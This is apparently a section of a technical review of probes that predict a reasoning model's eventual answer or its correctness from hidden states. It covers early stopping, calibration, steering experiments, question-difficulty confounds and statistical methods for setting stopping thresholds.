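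Forced answering can be less reliable in the middle of a trace than at its start. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* forced answers throughout traces of addition problems. Many of the answers forced before the reasoning began were correct, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Boppana and colleagues also saw forced-answer accuracy fall in the second half of the trace in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models, while the probe's accuracy did not. Interrupting a calculation may make a model more likely to answer with a partial result. An eventual-answer head avoids this problem because it reads the trace without interrupting it.

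### Calibration and early exit

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to end traces early. They stopped each trace at the first point where the probe's confidence in its top option reached a set threshold, and took that option as the answer without prompting the model for one.

This requires the confidence to be meaningful. The calibration curves for DeepSeek-R1 stay close to the diagonal on both datasets. GPT-OSS's curve does too on MMLU-Redux, but its probe is overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. The paper describes the DeepSeek-R1 curves as tracking forced-answer accuracy, so a reading of 90% doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being correct.

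The paper gives different savings in different places, and so does the summary that Boppana and colleagues published on the website of Goodfire, where most of them work. Accuracy here is relative to the model's accuracy when it finishes reasoning.

| Where the figure appears | Model and questions | Confidence threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | MMLU-Redux | Not given | Up to 80% | "Similar" |
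| Abstract | GPQA-Diamond | Not given | Up to 30% | "Similar" |
| Body | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| Body | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| Website | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 95% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| Website | GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | Not given | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| Website | GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The abstract's 80% presumably comes from a threshold below 95%. The gain of 0.8% on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question out of 157.

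The probe was trained to predict the model's eventual answers, but these accuracies measure how often its predictions match the correct answers. That is the right measure for someone who wants correct answers with less computation, but a poor guide to how well the probe predicts the model. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. At the exit point, the probe predicts the model's eventual answer on 76 of those 80 questions and on 10 of the 20 the model gets wrong. On two of the remaining 10, it predicts the correct answer instead. The probe therefore gets 78 questions right, or 97.5% of the model's accuracy, but it has predicted only 86 of the model's 100 answers.

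### Decoding the answer before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues asked whether a head could predict a model's eventual answer before the model had written any reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models, and four sets of yes-or-no questions, each split into 500 for training and 500 for testing. To build the head, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They scored each test question by the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the resulting direction.

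The AUC was at least 0.988 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It was 0.808–0.961 for judging the plausibility of sentences about sport and 0.688–0.878 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on deduction, where it raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. When reasoning contributes more to the answer, the answer is harder to decode before the reasoning begins.

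Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction influences the answer by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at every token the model generates. They took questions the model had answered correctly and steered towards the opposite answer. As a control, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to the decoded one. The decoded direction always flipped more answers, but the control still had a sizeable effect. The control's flip rate tended to level off near 50%, as it would if the model were guessing between two options. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso's workshop abstract of the same study, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports flips in over 50% of cases. The full paper's abstract says only that steering "often" flips answers and that it clearly beat the control for most pairs of model and dataset.

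Some steered models reasoned correctly and then gave a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that steering can change the answer without first changing the written reasoning. Others invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that choosing a falsehood that fits the answer takes intact reasoning, so these changed answers don't look like a general breakdown. But of the 200 steered traces they had classified a second time to check consistency, 108 were originally labeled as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, so breakdown probably explains part of the effect.

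The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased the choice of the last word directly, without changing anything that existed before the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the answer.

An answer that a head can decode this early may still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 model-dataset pairs. But when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52–78% changed on the anachronism questions, where the AUC had been almost perfect.

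Results for reasoning models are mixed. On GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues achieved an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering did no better than the control even for those. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call a tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

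Removing a direction is another way to test its influence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer token from the hidden states. For one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. But a direction that can be decoded may not affect the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* decoded whether a column of an addition receives a carry with 71–74% accuracy, against a baseline of 57%. Steering along that direction moved the model's answer no more than random directions did.

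### When the head solves the question itself

If a model is usually correct, a head that predicts the correct answer will usually match the model's answer. The head might compute the correct answer from the question, using the hidden states only as an encoding of the text. Or the hidden states might contain a correct answer that the model won't give.

Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels to check whether their real probe reads out information or does its own computation. The random-label probe scored 28%, about chance, and they conclude that the real probe reads out information. This is weak support for their conclusion, because a head can't learn anything from random labels that applies to new questions, so even a head capable of solving the questions would score at chance. The result is evidence against leaks between the training and test sets.

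Comparing layers is more informative. The early layers also have access to the question, so a head that solved it unaided should succeed there too. For DeepSeek-R1, heads succeed only from around layer 20, but for GPT-OSS, heads on the first few layers also have some success. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), which trained probes on both kinds of label, uses the same check and finds that only probes on deeper layers predict the correct result with high accuracy. This suggests that the model, rather than the probe, computes the result, but not that the model will act on it.

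The most direct way to check whether a head predicts the model's answer rather than the correct one is to score it only on traces that end in a wrong answer. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, a head that always predicts the correct answer matches the model on 90% of all traces but on none of the 100 wrong ones. A head that follows the model might also score 90% overall, by matching its answer on 810 of the 900 correct traces and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Picking at random among the three incorrect options would give 33% on the wrong traces, so a head should clearly beat that.

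Even then, the head may have learned which wrong options most models tend to choose. A second head trained on the question alone shows what score such knowledge can reach, and any improvement over that score has to come from the trace. This comparison is also useful for correctness labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues predicted mathematical errors almost as well from the first 5% of a trace as from all of it. They suggest that faulty reasoning becomes unstable immediately, but a head that recognised hard questions would produce the same result.

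At 95% accuracy, 528 questions would yield only about 26 wrong traces, and a score of 50% on 26 traces has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Harder questions yield more wrong traces. Sampling several traces per question also yields more, but the analysis should then treat traces from the same question as a group. Only the test set should be restricted to wrong traces, because a head trained exclusively on them could learn to find the correct answer and avoid it.

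*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) followed the same rule in a related test, predicting from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The predictors used either that model's hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. The two models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of the questions, so whatever predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. On questions that only one of them got right, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

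Their design would also work for predicting eventual answers. Researchers would have a second model read the same prefixes, train an identical head on its hidden states to predict the first model's answers, and compare the two heads on traces that end in a wrong answer. Since both models read the same text, better predictions from the first model's hidden states would suggest that those states contain something the second model couldn't get from the text.

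A monitor that reads the text can solve the question itself. If it does, it will predict a good model's answers from the first step, and the trace will seem to reveal more than it does. Boppana and colleagues told their monitor not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to answer "N/A" when in doubt. The monitor may still solve the question despite these instructions, which can also make it abstain too often. Every "N/A" is a missed prediction, while the probe always picks an option and gets some right by luck. Reporting how often the monitor abstains, and how accurate it is when it doesn't, would show how much of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from abstaining too often.

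The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled traces, while the monitor had only a prompt. A text-reading head trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. If it matched the probe early in the trace, that would mean the text contained the information and the monitor failed to detect it.

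## Training a head on correct answers

Labelling traces for a ground-truth head requires an answer key and a way to check the model's answers against it. The head can learn errors in the key or in the checking.

### Grading the answers

Most studies use mathematics and logic, where answers are easy to check. For synthetic tasks, a program can compute the correct answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) labelled logic puzzles with a truth-table checker. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model to reach a target number by combining six others, and labelled each step by whether the target was still reachable. Where there is no answer key, researchers can train on disagreement among sampled answers, as semantic entropy probes do, but this is a different label from correctness.

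Free-form answers often need a second language model as grader. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to grade their training data, and paid master's students to grade 1,000 test answers from each of three sets of maths problems. The students agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9–94.8% of the answers. If the students were right, a head that predicted true correctness perfectly would score only 91–95% against the automatic grades. Random grading errors mostly lower a head's measured accuracy. Systematic errors are harder to notice, because a head that learns them scores higher. For example, if the grader rejects correct answers in an unusual format, the head can learn to recognise that format.

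Some answers count as wrong only because the model ran out of tokens. In Kirin's test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. A head trained on the 224-token labels could do well by predicting which solutions would be long. Zhang and colleagues allow 30,000 tokens and discard any trace that exceeds the limit, which probably removes some of the hardest questions.

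Where you cut a trace can also leak the label. Kirin's original GSM8K test ended the prefix before the reference number first appeared, to keep the answer out of the head's input. But the label depends on that number, so the prefix's length carried information about the label.

Strong models are usually right, which leaves few wrong answers to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the share of correct intermediate answers ranged from 21% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on logic puzzles to 84% for larger models on mathematics. To compensate, they weighted correct and wrong answers differently in the loss. If correct answers have weight c and wrong ones have weight 1, the ideal output for a prefix with a true probability p of being correct is

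cp / (cp + 1 − p)

With c = 0.25 and p = 0.8, this is 0.5. The weighting keeps the ideal outputs in the same order, so their AUC stays the same, but they are no longer probabilities of being correct. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a factor that scales the weight, which may be why their outputs stayed fairly well calibrated.

Afzal and colleagues instead selected equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Before this selection, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 22% of the olympiad problems. If a head trained on the balanced set outputs 0.70, the corresponding probability of a correct answer on the original set is about 0.40, because the odds of 0.70/0.30 must be multiplied by 0.22/0.78.

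### The current answer or the eventual one

Grading the eventual answer takes one check per trace, while grading the current answer takes one per prefix, usually after forced answering. Wu and colleagues get both the correctness label and the stability label from the same forced answers. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses both labels, training the same kind of head on either one.

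A model forced to answer early can give a different answer from its eventual one, even near the end of a trace. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama-3.1-8B after 99% of its tokens and told it to answer in two or three words. On olympiad problems, only 57 of 100 forced answers matched the ones the model gave when it wasn't interrupted. Labels for the model's current answer therefore depend partly on how researchers interrupt it.

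Labels for the eventual answer depend on how the trace continues, including how long it is allowed to run. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sampled continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens from various points in a trace. For one small model, the success rate on some problems jumped partway through, which looked like a breakthrough. But with 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems from prefixes of only 16 tokens. The jumps marked the point where the rest of the solution began to fit within the shorter limit. Wang and colleagues are similarly careful with their labels, applying an outcome only to states whose remaining steps all followed the same procedure.

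Heads trained on different notions of correctness may also use different features. Nwadike and colleagues looked for directions in their model's activations that separate reachable from unreachable targets, and others that separate traces with correct final answers from those with incorrect ones. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was at most about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

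### Cumulative labels

A *cumulative label* becomes 1 at the model's first correct answer and stays 1 from then on. It records whether the model has found the correct answer yet, which seems to be what a stopping rule needs. In the hypothetical trace in the table, the model finds the correct answer, C, and later abandons it.

| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
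| Forced answer | B | C | C | D | D |
| Current answer correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct now and at every later check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head that predicts the cumulative label perfectly would output 1 at check 5, and a system that stopped there would return D. The label also never falls during a trace, so a head can do well on it by estimating how much of the trace has passed.

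*Settle* uses the strictest label, shown in the last row. Stopping at the first position with this label requires knowing the rest of the trace, but it shows how much a perfect rule could gain. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, stopping there would raise one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 94.4% and cut the average trace from 4,151 tokens to 1,704. With a limit of 16,000, accuracy rises by only 1.4 points, so most of the gain at 8,000 probably comes from traces that ran out of tokens.

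*TRACES* (2026) finds that models still change their answers after first reaching the correct one, though less often than before. Its stopping method sometimes ends a trace on a wrong answer after the model had already found the right one.

A cumulative label can occasionally be more accurate than a label for the current answer. In the trace from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* that began with 27 zeros, the model first gave the correct value, −24/25, at the 36th forced answer. The next 14 answers were single letters, although the expected answer was a number, and the last seven were −24/25 again. The label for the current answer drops to 0 for those 14 answers, but the model had probably not abandoned its result. Removing malformed answers before grading would avoid this problem without hiding real reversals.

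### Probing intermediate answers

Zhang and colleagues trained heads to predict whether intermediate answers were correct for six reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, the AIME mathematics competition and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

They divided each trace into paragraphs and began a new chunk at phrases such as "wait" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answers in the chunks and graded them. They merged chunks that had no answer into the closest chunk that did. The head's input was the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the chunk. The head could be a small neural network, but for many combinations of model and dataset their search selected a linear probe.

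In Zhang and colleagues' tables, every AUC is above 0.7 except one of 0.67. The *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, is below 0.1 in 21 of 24 cases and 0.13 or 0.14 in the other three. Their text describes every AUC as above 0.7 and every ECE as below 0.1. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model had an AUC above 0.9 on AIME, but that test set had only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

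They also tested the probes on datasets not used to train them. The table gives the AUC and then the ECE for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

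The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME, which had an AUC of 0.80, but the KnowLogic probe's probabilities were off by 0.31 on average. Differences in how often the model is right may contribute to this error but can't fully explain it. This model's intermediate answers were correct 44% of the time on KnowLogic, which is much closer to the 35% on AIME than to the roughly 77% on MATH.

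Zhang and colleagues next trained a probe to predict whether an answer the model hadn't written yet would be correct. For the same Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way in, 10% lower at the midpoint and 5% lower just before the end. They concluded that early positions already carry a significant signal. The accuracies alone are weak evidence for this, because a head that always predicted "correct" would be right about 77% of the time. AUC is a better measure, and it also rose towards the end of the chunk.

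A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning traces improves a model's ability to check itself. When they used the reasoning model's probe to stop traces early, they saved 24% of tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A stricter threshold saved 19% and kept accuracy at 88.6%.

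### Predicting success almost immediately

Other heads predict, after very little reasoning, whether the eventual answer will be correct. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH and trained linear probes on its hidden states at fixed points in the trace. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probes reached an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David concludes that the model internally assesses its chances of success almost from the start.

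Some of the traces labeled "incorrect" were probably unfinished rather than wrong, because David limited the outputs to 512 tokens and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit.

Afzal and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, reason step by step when asked but are not reasoning models. On balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%, the probes were right 60.0–76.4% of the time. BERT, an older language model, scored 53.5–69.1% when trained to make the same prediction from the text.

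Reading more of the trace improved the probe's accuracy on some datasets but not on others. For Llama, accuracy on the algebra problems in AQuA rose from 60.0% before the first token to 69.4% at the end of the trace, while accuracy on olympiad problems went from 76.4% to 75.9%. Afzal and colleagues take this to mean that the model encodes key information early. The same result would also occur if the probe had learned to recognise which olympiad problems are too hard for the model.

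### Recognising hard questions

Difficulty alone can account for much of David's result. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the problems in the easy half and 32.1% of those in the hard half, so a predictor given only a problem's half would have an AUC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. Difficulty also varies within each half, so these scores may partly reflect it too.

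This shortcut mainly affects correctness labels. A question's difficulty doesn't help a head predict whether the model will choose B or C, although it may help the head predict stability, since models probably change their answers more on hard questions.

Researchers can measure the shortcut by running the model several times on each question and comparing correct and incorrect runs of the same question. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, did this for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine attempts out of ten and another in one out of ten. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt with its task's failure rate. The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The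 predictor orders 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties because both attempts are at the same task, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, even though the predictor uses no information about individual attempts.

In general,

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × across-task AUC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If each question has only one trace, w is zero, and the pooled AUC can't show whether a head has learned anything about the trace itself. Repeated runs don't solve this unless researchers report the within-task AUC separately. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of pairs came from different tasks or models. In one of them, a predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-task AUC of exactly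 0.5.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, made the same comparison for reasoning traces, with 32 traces per question from four models. Bulut rebuilt David's experiment with public data from a different reasoning model. The data included 256 traces for each of 128 MATH problems.

| Source | What the predictor reads | AUC across questions or tasks | AUC within one question or task |
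|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | Hidden states after 4 tokens, MATH | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| He and colleagues | Hidden states at reasoning steps, GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| He and colleagues | The same, MATH | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| He and colleagues | The same, logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | An agent's behaviour over 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | An agent's behaviour over 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
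| Kirin | Hidden states after 48 tokens, logic puzzles | 0.683 | 0.740 |

Bulut reproduced David's high AUC almost exactly, but it disappeared when comparing traces for the same question. This is strong evidence that such early probes mostly detect how difficult the question is. Traces may still contain an early sign of failure, because a head trained on pooled data may learn the difficulty signal and miss a weaker one. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. Its within-problem AUC was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of these, the failed traces were much shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with hardly any reasoning.

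Kirin's result is an exception in the table, but it rests on 73 pairs of answers to 43 questions. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe worked mainly when the wrong answer appeared earlier in its trace than the right answer did in the other trace. It ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. It may have detected that the model was answering too early. On GSM8K and on a second model, the intervals were too wide to show whether the probe did better than chance.

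For agents, the within-task signal grew as the run went on and was stronger for weaker models. Hidden-state probes on the first ten turns had an average within-task AUC of only about 0.51. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early when they were predicted to fail helped only when the within-task AUC was about 0.84–0.93. Information about difficulty was much more useful for deciding which tasks to attempt. With one model and a budget of 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated success rate and token use solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took them in turn. A head that predicts question difficulty can therefore help a system allocate computation, even if it can't detect whether the current trace has gone wrong.

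### What a hidden-state head has to beat

Length is a simple baseline. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fitted a predictor to three measures of how far a run had progressed. Its pooled AUC was 0.03–0.09 higher than that of their best hidden-state probe, although within tasks it did no better than guessing. David's length baseline was much easier to beat, because length can't distinguish between prefixes cut after the same number of tokens.

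Cutting traces at a percentage of their length, as Afzal and colleagues do, also gives the predictor information that isn't available while the model is still writing, because the length of a 25% prefix reveals the length of the whole trace. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor, its AUC was 0.630 at the 25% point but 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUC of 0.614.

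A second baseline is a head that reads only the text. Afzal and colleagues' probes beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points before the model generated its first token, and the smallest gap is about the size of the sampling error on 1,000 examples. In some wrong answers, Mistral wrote that the question's options must contain a mistake, which a text classifier can easily detect. Stronger text models are harder to beat. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a fine-tuned text classifier predicted correctness about as well as the probe (AUC 0.770 and 0.758, respectively).

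A third baseline should use only the question. Bulut's baseline included the problem's official difficulty level, its topic and simple counts such as the number of characters. Its AUC was 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.85, an increase too small to distinguish from zero with that sample. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt would be a stronger baseline, because it can also capture how hard the question is for the model being tested. If several traces per question are available, the success rate of the question's other traces is an even stronger baseline. On 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces, this rate alone had an AUC of 0.873.

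Zhang and colleagues report none of these question-level comparisons, and Bulut predicts that their results would shrink substantially under them. Their data would allow a direct test, because a single trace often contains both right and wrong intermediate answers to the same question. Later answers may be right more often, so a comparison between them should also account for position in the trace.

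### Does the model have the information?

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probes could often predict which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after reasoning, whether it would decline to answer, and whether it would break a required format. On 27 text classification datasets, they skipped the reasoning whenever the probe was confident and used its prediction as the answer. This reduced inference compute by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4%.

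But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, the results were close to random, even though the hidden states could be used to predict which option the model would choose. They suggest that a simple probe can use only knowledge already encoded in the model's activations, so it can't detect errors that the model itself couldn't detect. A model's internal state may be much the same whether it has learned a falsehood or a fact.

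This explanation can't hold for every kind of question. Afzal and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B before it generated its first token, and predicted its success on olympiad problems with 76.4% accuracy. They used a small neural network and 10,000 training examples per dataset, which may have helped. The difficulty of their questions was probably also easier to detect. On AQuA, the only multiple-choice dataset of the three, the Llama probe's accuracy was only 60.0%.

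Lucky guesses make multiple-choice errors harder to predict, but they don't explain a result near chance. Suppose a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. A head that could distinguish these two groups would still predict correctness with an AUC of 0.90. Either Ashok and May's probes couldn't detect when the model was guessing, or most of the model's errors were confident answers rather than guesses.

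The timing of the prediction also matters. Working through a problem can produce evidence that didn't exist at the end of the prompt, such as two calculations that disagree. Zhang and colleagues' probes read the hidden states after the model has reached an answer, so their success is compatible with Ashok and May's negative result. The positive results from before or just after the start of reasoning challenge that result more directly, but question difficulty probably explains most of them, because a model can encode that a question is hard without encoding that its own answer is wrong.

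## Checking calibration and setting a stopping threshold

A system that uses a head to end traces early needs a threshold for the head's output above which it stops. Choosing that threshold is easier if the head is calibrated, meaning that its outputs match how often the predicted event happens. Any claim about calibration has to specify the event. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes confidence calibration as matching a model's confidence to the likelihood that its predictions are correct. By that definition, a perfect stability head would be miscalibrated, because a stable answer can be wrong.

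### Measuring calibration

To draw a *reliability curve*, sort held-out prefixes into bins by the head's output, and plot the average output in each bin against the share of its prefixes for which the event happened. For a calibrated head, the curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average output in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|

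Here n_b is the number of prefixes in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a head outputs 0.6 for 100 prefixes and 0.9 for another 100, and the event happens for 55 of the first group and 80 of the second. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.075. The Brier score is 0.210. A head that outputs 0.675, the overall frequency, for every prefix has an ECE of zero, but it can't help choose when to stop because its output never changes. Its Brier score is 0.219, slightly worse than the first head's, because the Brier score also depends on how well a head separates likely cases from unlikely ones. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) therefore trains its correctness probe on both the accuracy and the calibration components of the Brier score.

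Small samples inflate the ECE. In a bin of 25 independent prefixes with a true frequency of 0.8, the observed frequency differs from the true one by about 0.06 on average, purely by chance.

### Scoring each head against both labels

Boppana et al. and Zhang et al. each checked their probes' calibration against only one kind of label. A fuller check scores each head against both. The table gives the results for the 100 look-alike traces described earlier, where the current answer is stable in 95 and correct in 71.

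| | Scored on stability | Scored on correctness of the current answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability head | 0.95 stated, 0.95 observed | 0.95 stated, 0.71 observed |
| Correctness head | 0.71 stated, 0.95 observed | 0.71 stated, 0.71 observed |

With real data, each cell would hold a reliability curve, an ECE and a Brier score.

The check needs repeating at several depths, because the gap between the labels changes along the trace, and a check made only on early prefixes could miss it. Suppose a model's eventual answers are right 74% of the time. A quarter of the way through the trace, 50% of its current answers might be stable and 42% correct, so treating stability as correctness would overstate the chance of being right by 8 points. Nine tenths of the way through, the shares might be 97% and 73%, a gap of 24 points. At the end, every answer is stable, and the gap equals the model's error rate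 of 26%.

Depth is best measured in tokens rather than as a percentage of the trace. Short traces then drop out of the later checks, so those checks cover only the harder questions.

| Pattern | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on stability, but too high on correctness by an amount that approaches the model's error rate | Someone is reading a stability head as a correctness head |
| Calibrated on correctness of the eventual answer, but too high on correctness of the current answer early in the trace | The training copied one outcome to every step, and someone is using the head to decide whether to stop now |
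| On its own label, high outputs are too high and low outputs too low | Overfitting |
| On its own label, all outputs are off in the same direction, but the ranking is good | Uncorrected class weights, or a test set with a different success rate |
| A stability head's output is too low on traces that keep a wrong answer | The head has partly learned correctness or question difficulty |
| All four cells look good late in the trace | The model is so rarely wrong that the test can't separate the labels |

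The intervals around these numbers should come from resampling questions, because prefixes of the same trace aren't independent. For example, with 20 prefixes from each of 50 traces and a frequency of 0.8, treating all 1,000 rows as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If all the prefixes of a trace have the same label, the correct standard error is 5.7 points.

A question-level bootstrap gives a 95% interval for each of the four cells. Each resample draws as many questions as the test set contains, with replacement, and keeps every trace and prefix of each question drawn. The interval is the middle 95% of a cell's values across a few thousand resamples. For a comparison of two heads, the difference is computed within each resample because both are tested on the same questions.

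Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, used such a bootstrap to measure response times. On 167 questions, one stopping rule took 0.80 times as long as full reasoning, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.87. They also report ranges over 50 random splits of one evaluation set, and note that these are not confidence intervals for a new sample of questions.

### From a probability to a stopping rule

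The usual rule stops at the first check where the head's output reaches a threshold. Wu and colleagues show a trace in which the model reaches the correct answer at step 38, where their stability probe outputs 0.717. The model then expresses doubt about the answer, and the output falls to 0.479 at step 40. At step 41 the model returns to the answer and the output rises to 0.985. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the trace at step 38, before the model rechecks its answer, and a threshold of 0.9 would stop it at step 41.

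Good calibration on prefixes doesn't ensure that it is safe to stop at the first output above a threshold. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 90 have outputs that rise above 0.9 after the answer has settled and stay there for 20 checks. The other 10 have an output above 0.9 at only one check, before the answer changes. Of the 1,810 prefixes above the threshold, 1,800 (99.4%) are stable, yet the rule stops 10 of the 100 traces on an answer the model would have changed. Settled traces supply most of the outputs above the threshold, but each trace stops only once, at its first such output. The error rate therefore has to be measured by running the whole rule on each trace.

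Liu and Wang (2025) trained a stopping rule without an answer key in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. Their label becomes 1 once the forced answer matches the model's eventual answer and no longer changes. They tuned the threshold on validation data. On MATH-500, the rule cut a 32-billion-parameter distilled model's token use by 17% and lowered its accuracy from 91% to 90%. A simpler rule, which stops after several identical forced answers in a row, lowered accuracy to 55%.

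An example from Dong and colleagues shows that a model can repeat a wrong answer before reaching the right one. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the task is to find the second person's age in ten years. Qwen3-32B eventually gives the correct answer, 109. When forced to answer after 0 and after 128 tokens, it gives the second person's current age, 99, both times, so a rule that stops at two matching answers would return 99.

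### Learn then Test

Tuning a threshold until its error rate on validation data looks acceptable tends to pick one that happened to do well on those questions. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Conformal Thinking*, using 50 validation questions in each of 40 random splits. The error rate on the test questions often exceeded the target, but it stayed below the target when they corrected for the size of the validation set.

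*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The user picks a tolerated risk α and an error level δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration questions, every threshold the procedure accepts has a true risk of at most α. This holds even if the head is uncalibrated, although a poor head will save little computation.

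1. Define an error. Here, the rule makes an error when it stops on an answer that differs from the eventual one.
2. List the thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues use 101 quantiles of the scores on their training questions.
3. For each threshold, run the complete stopping rule on all n calibration questions and count the errors, k. A trace that never reaches the threshold runs to its end and counts as no error. Each question supplies one outcome, however many prefixes its trace has.
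4. Compute the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk were exactly α:

   p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

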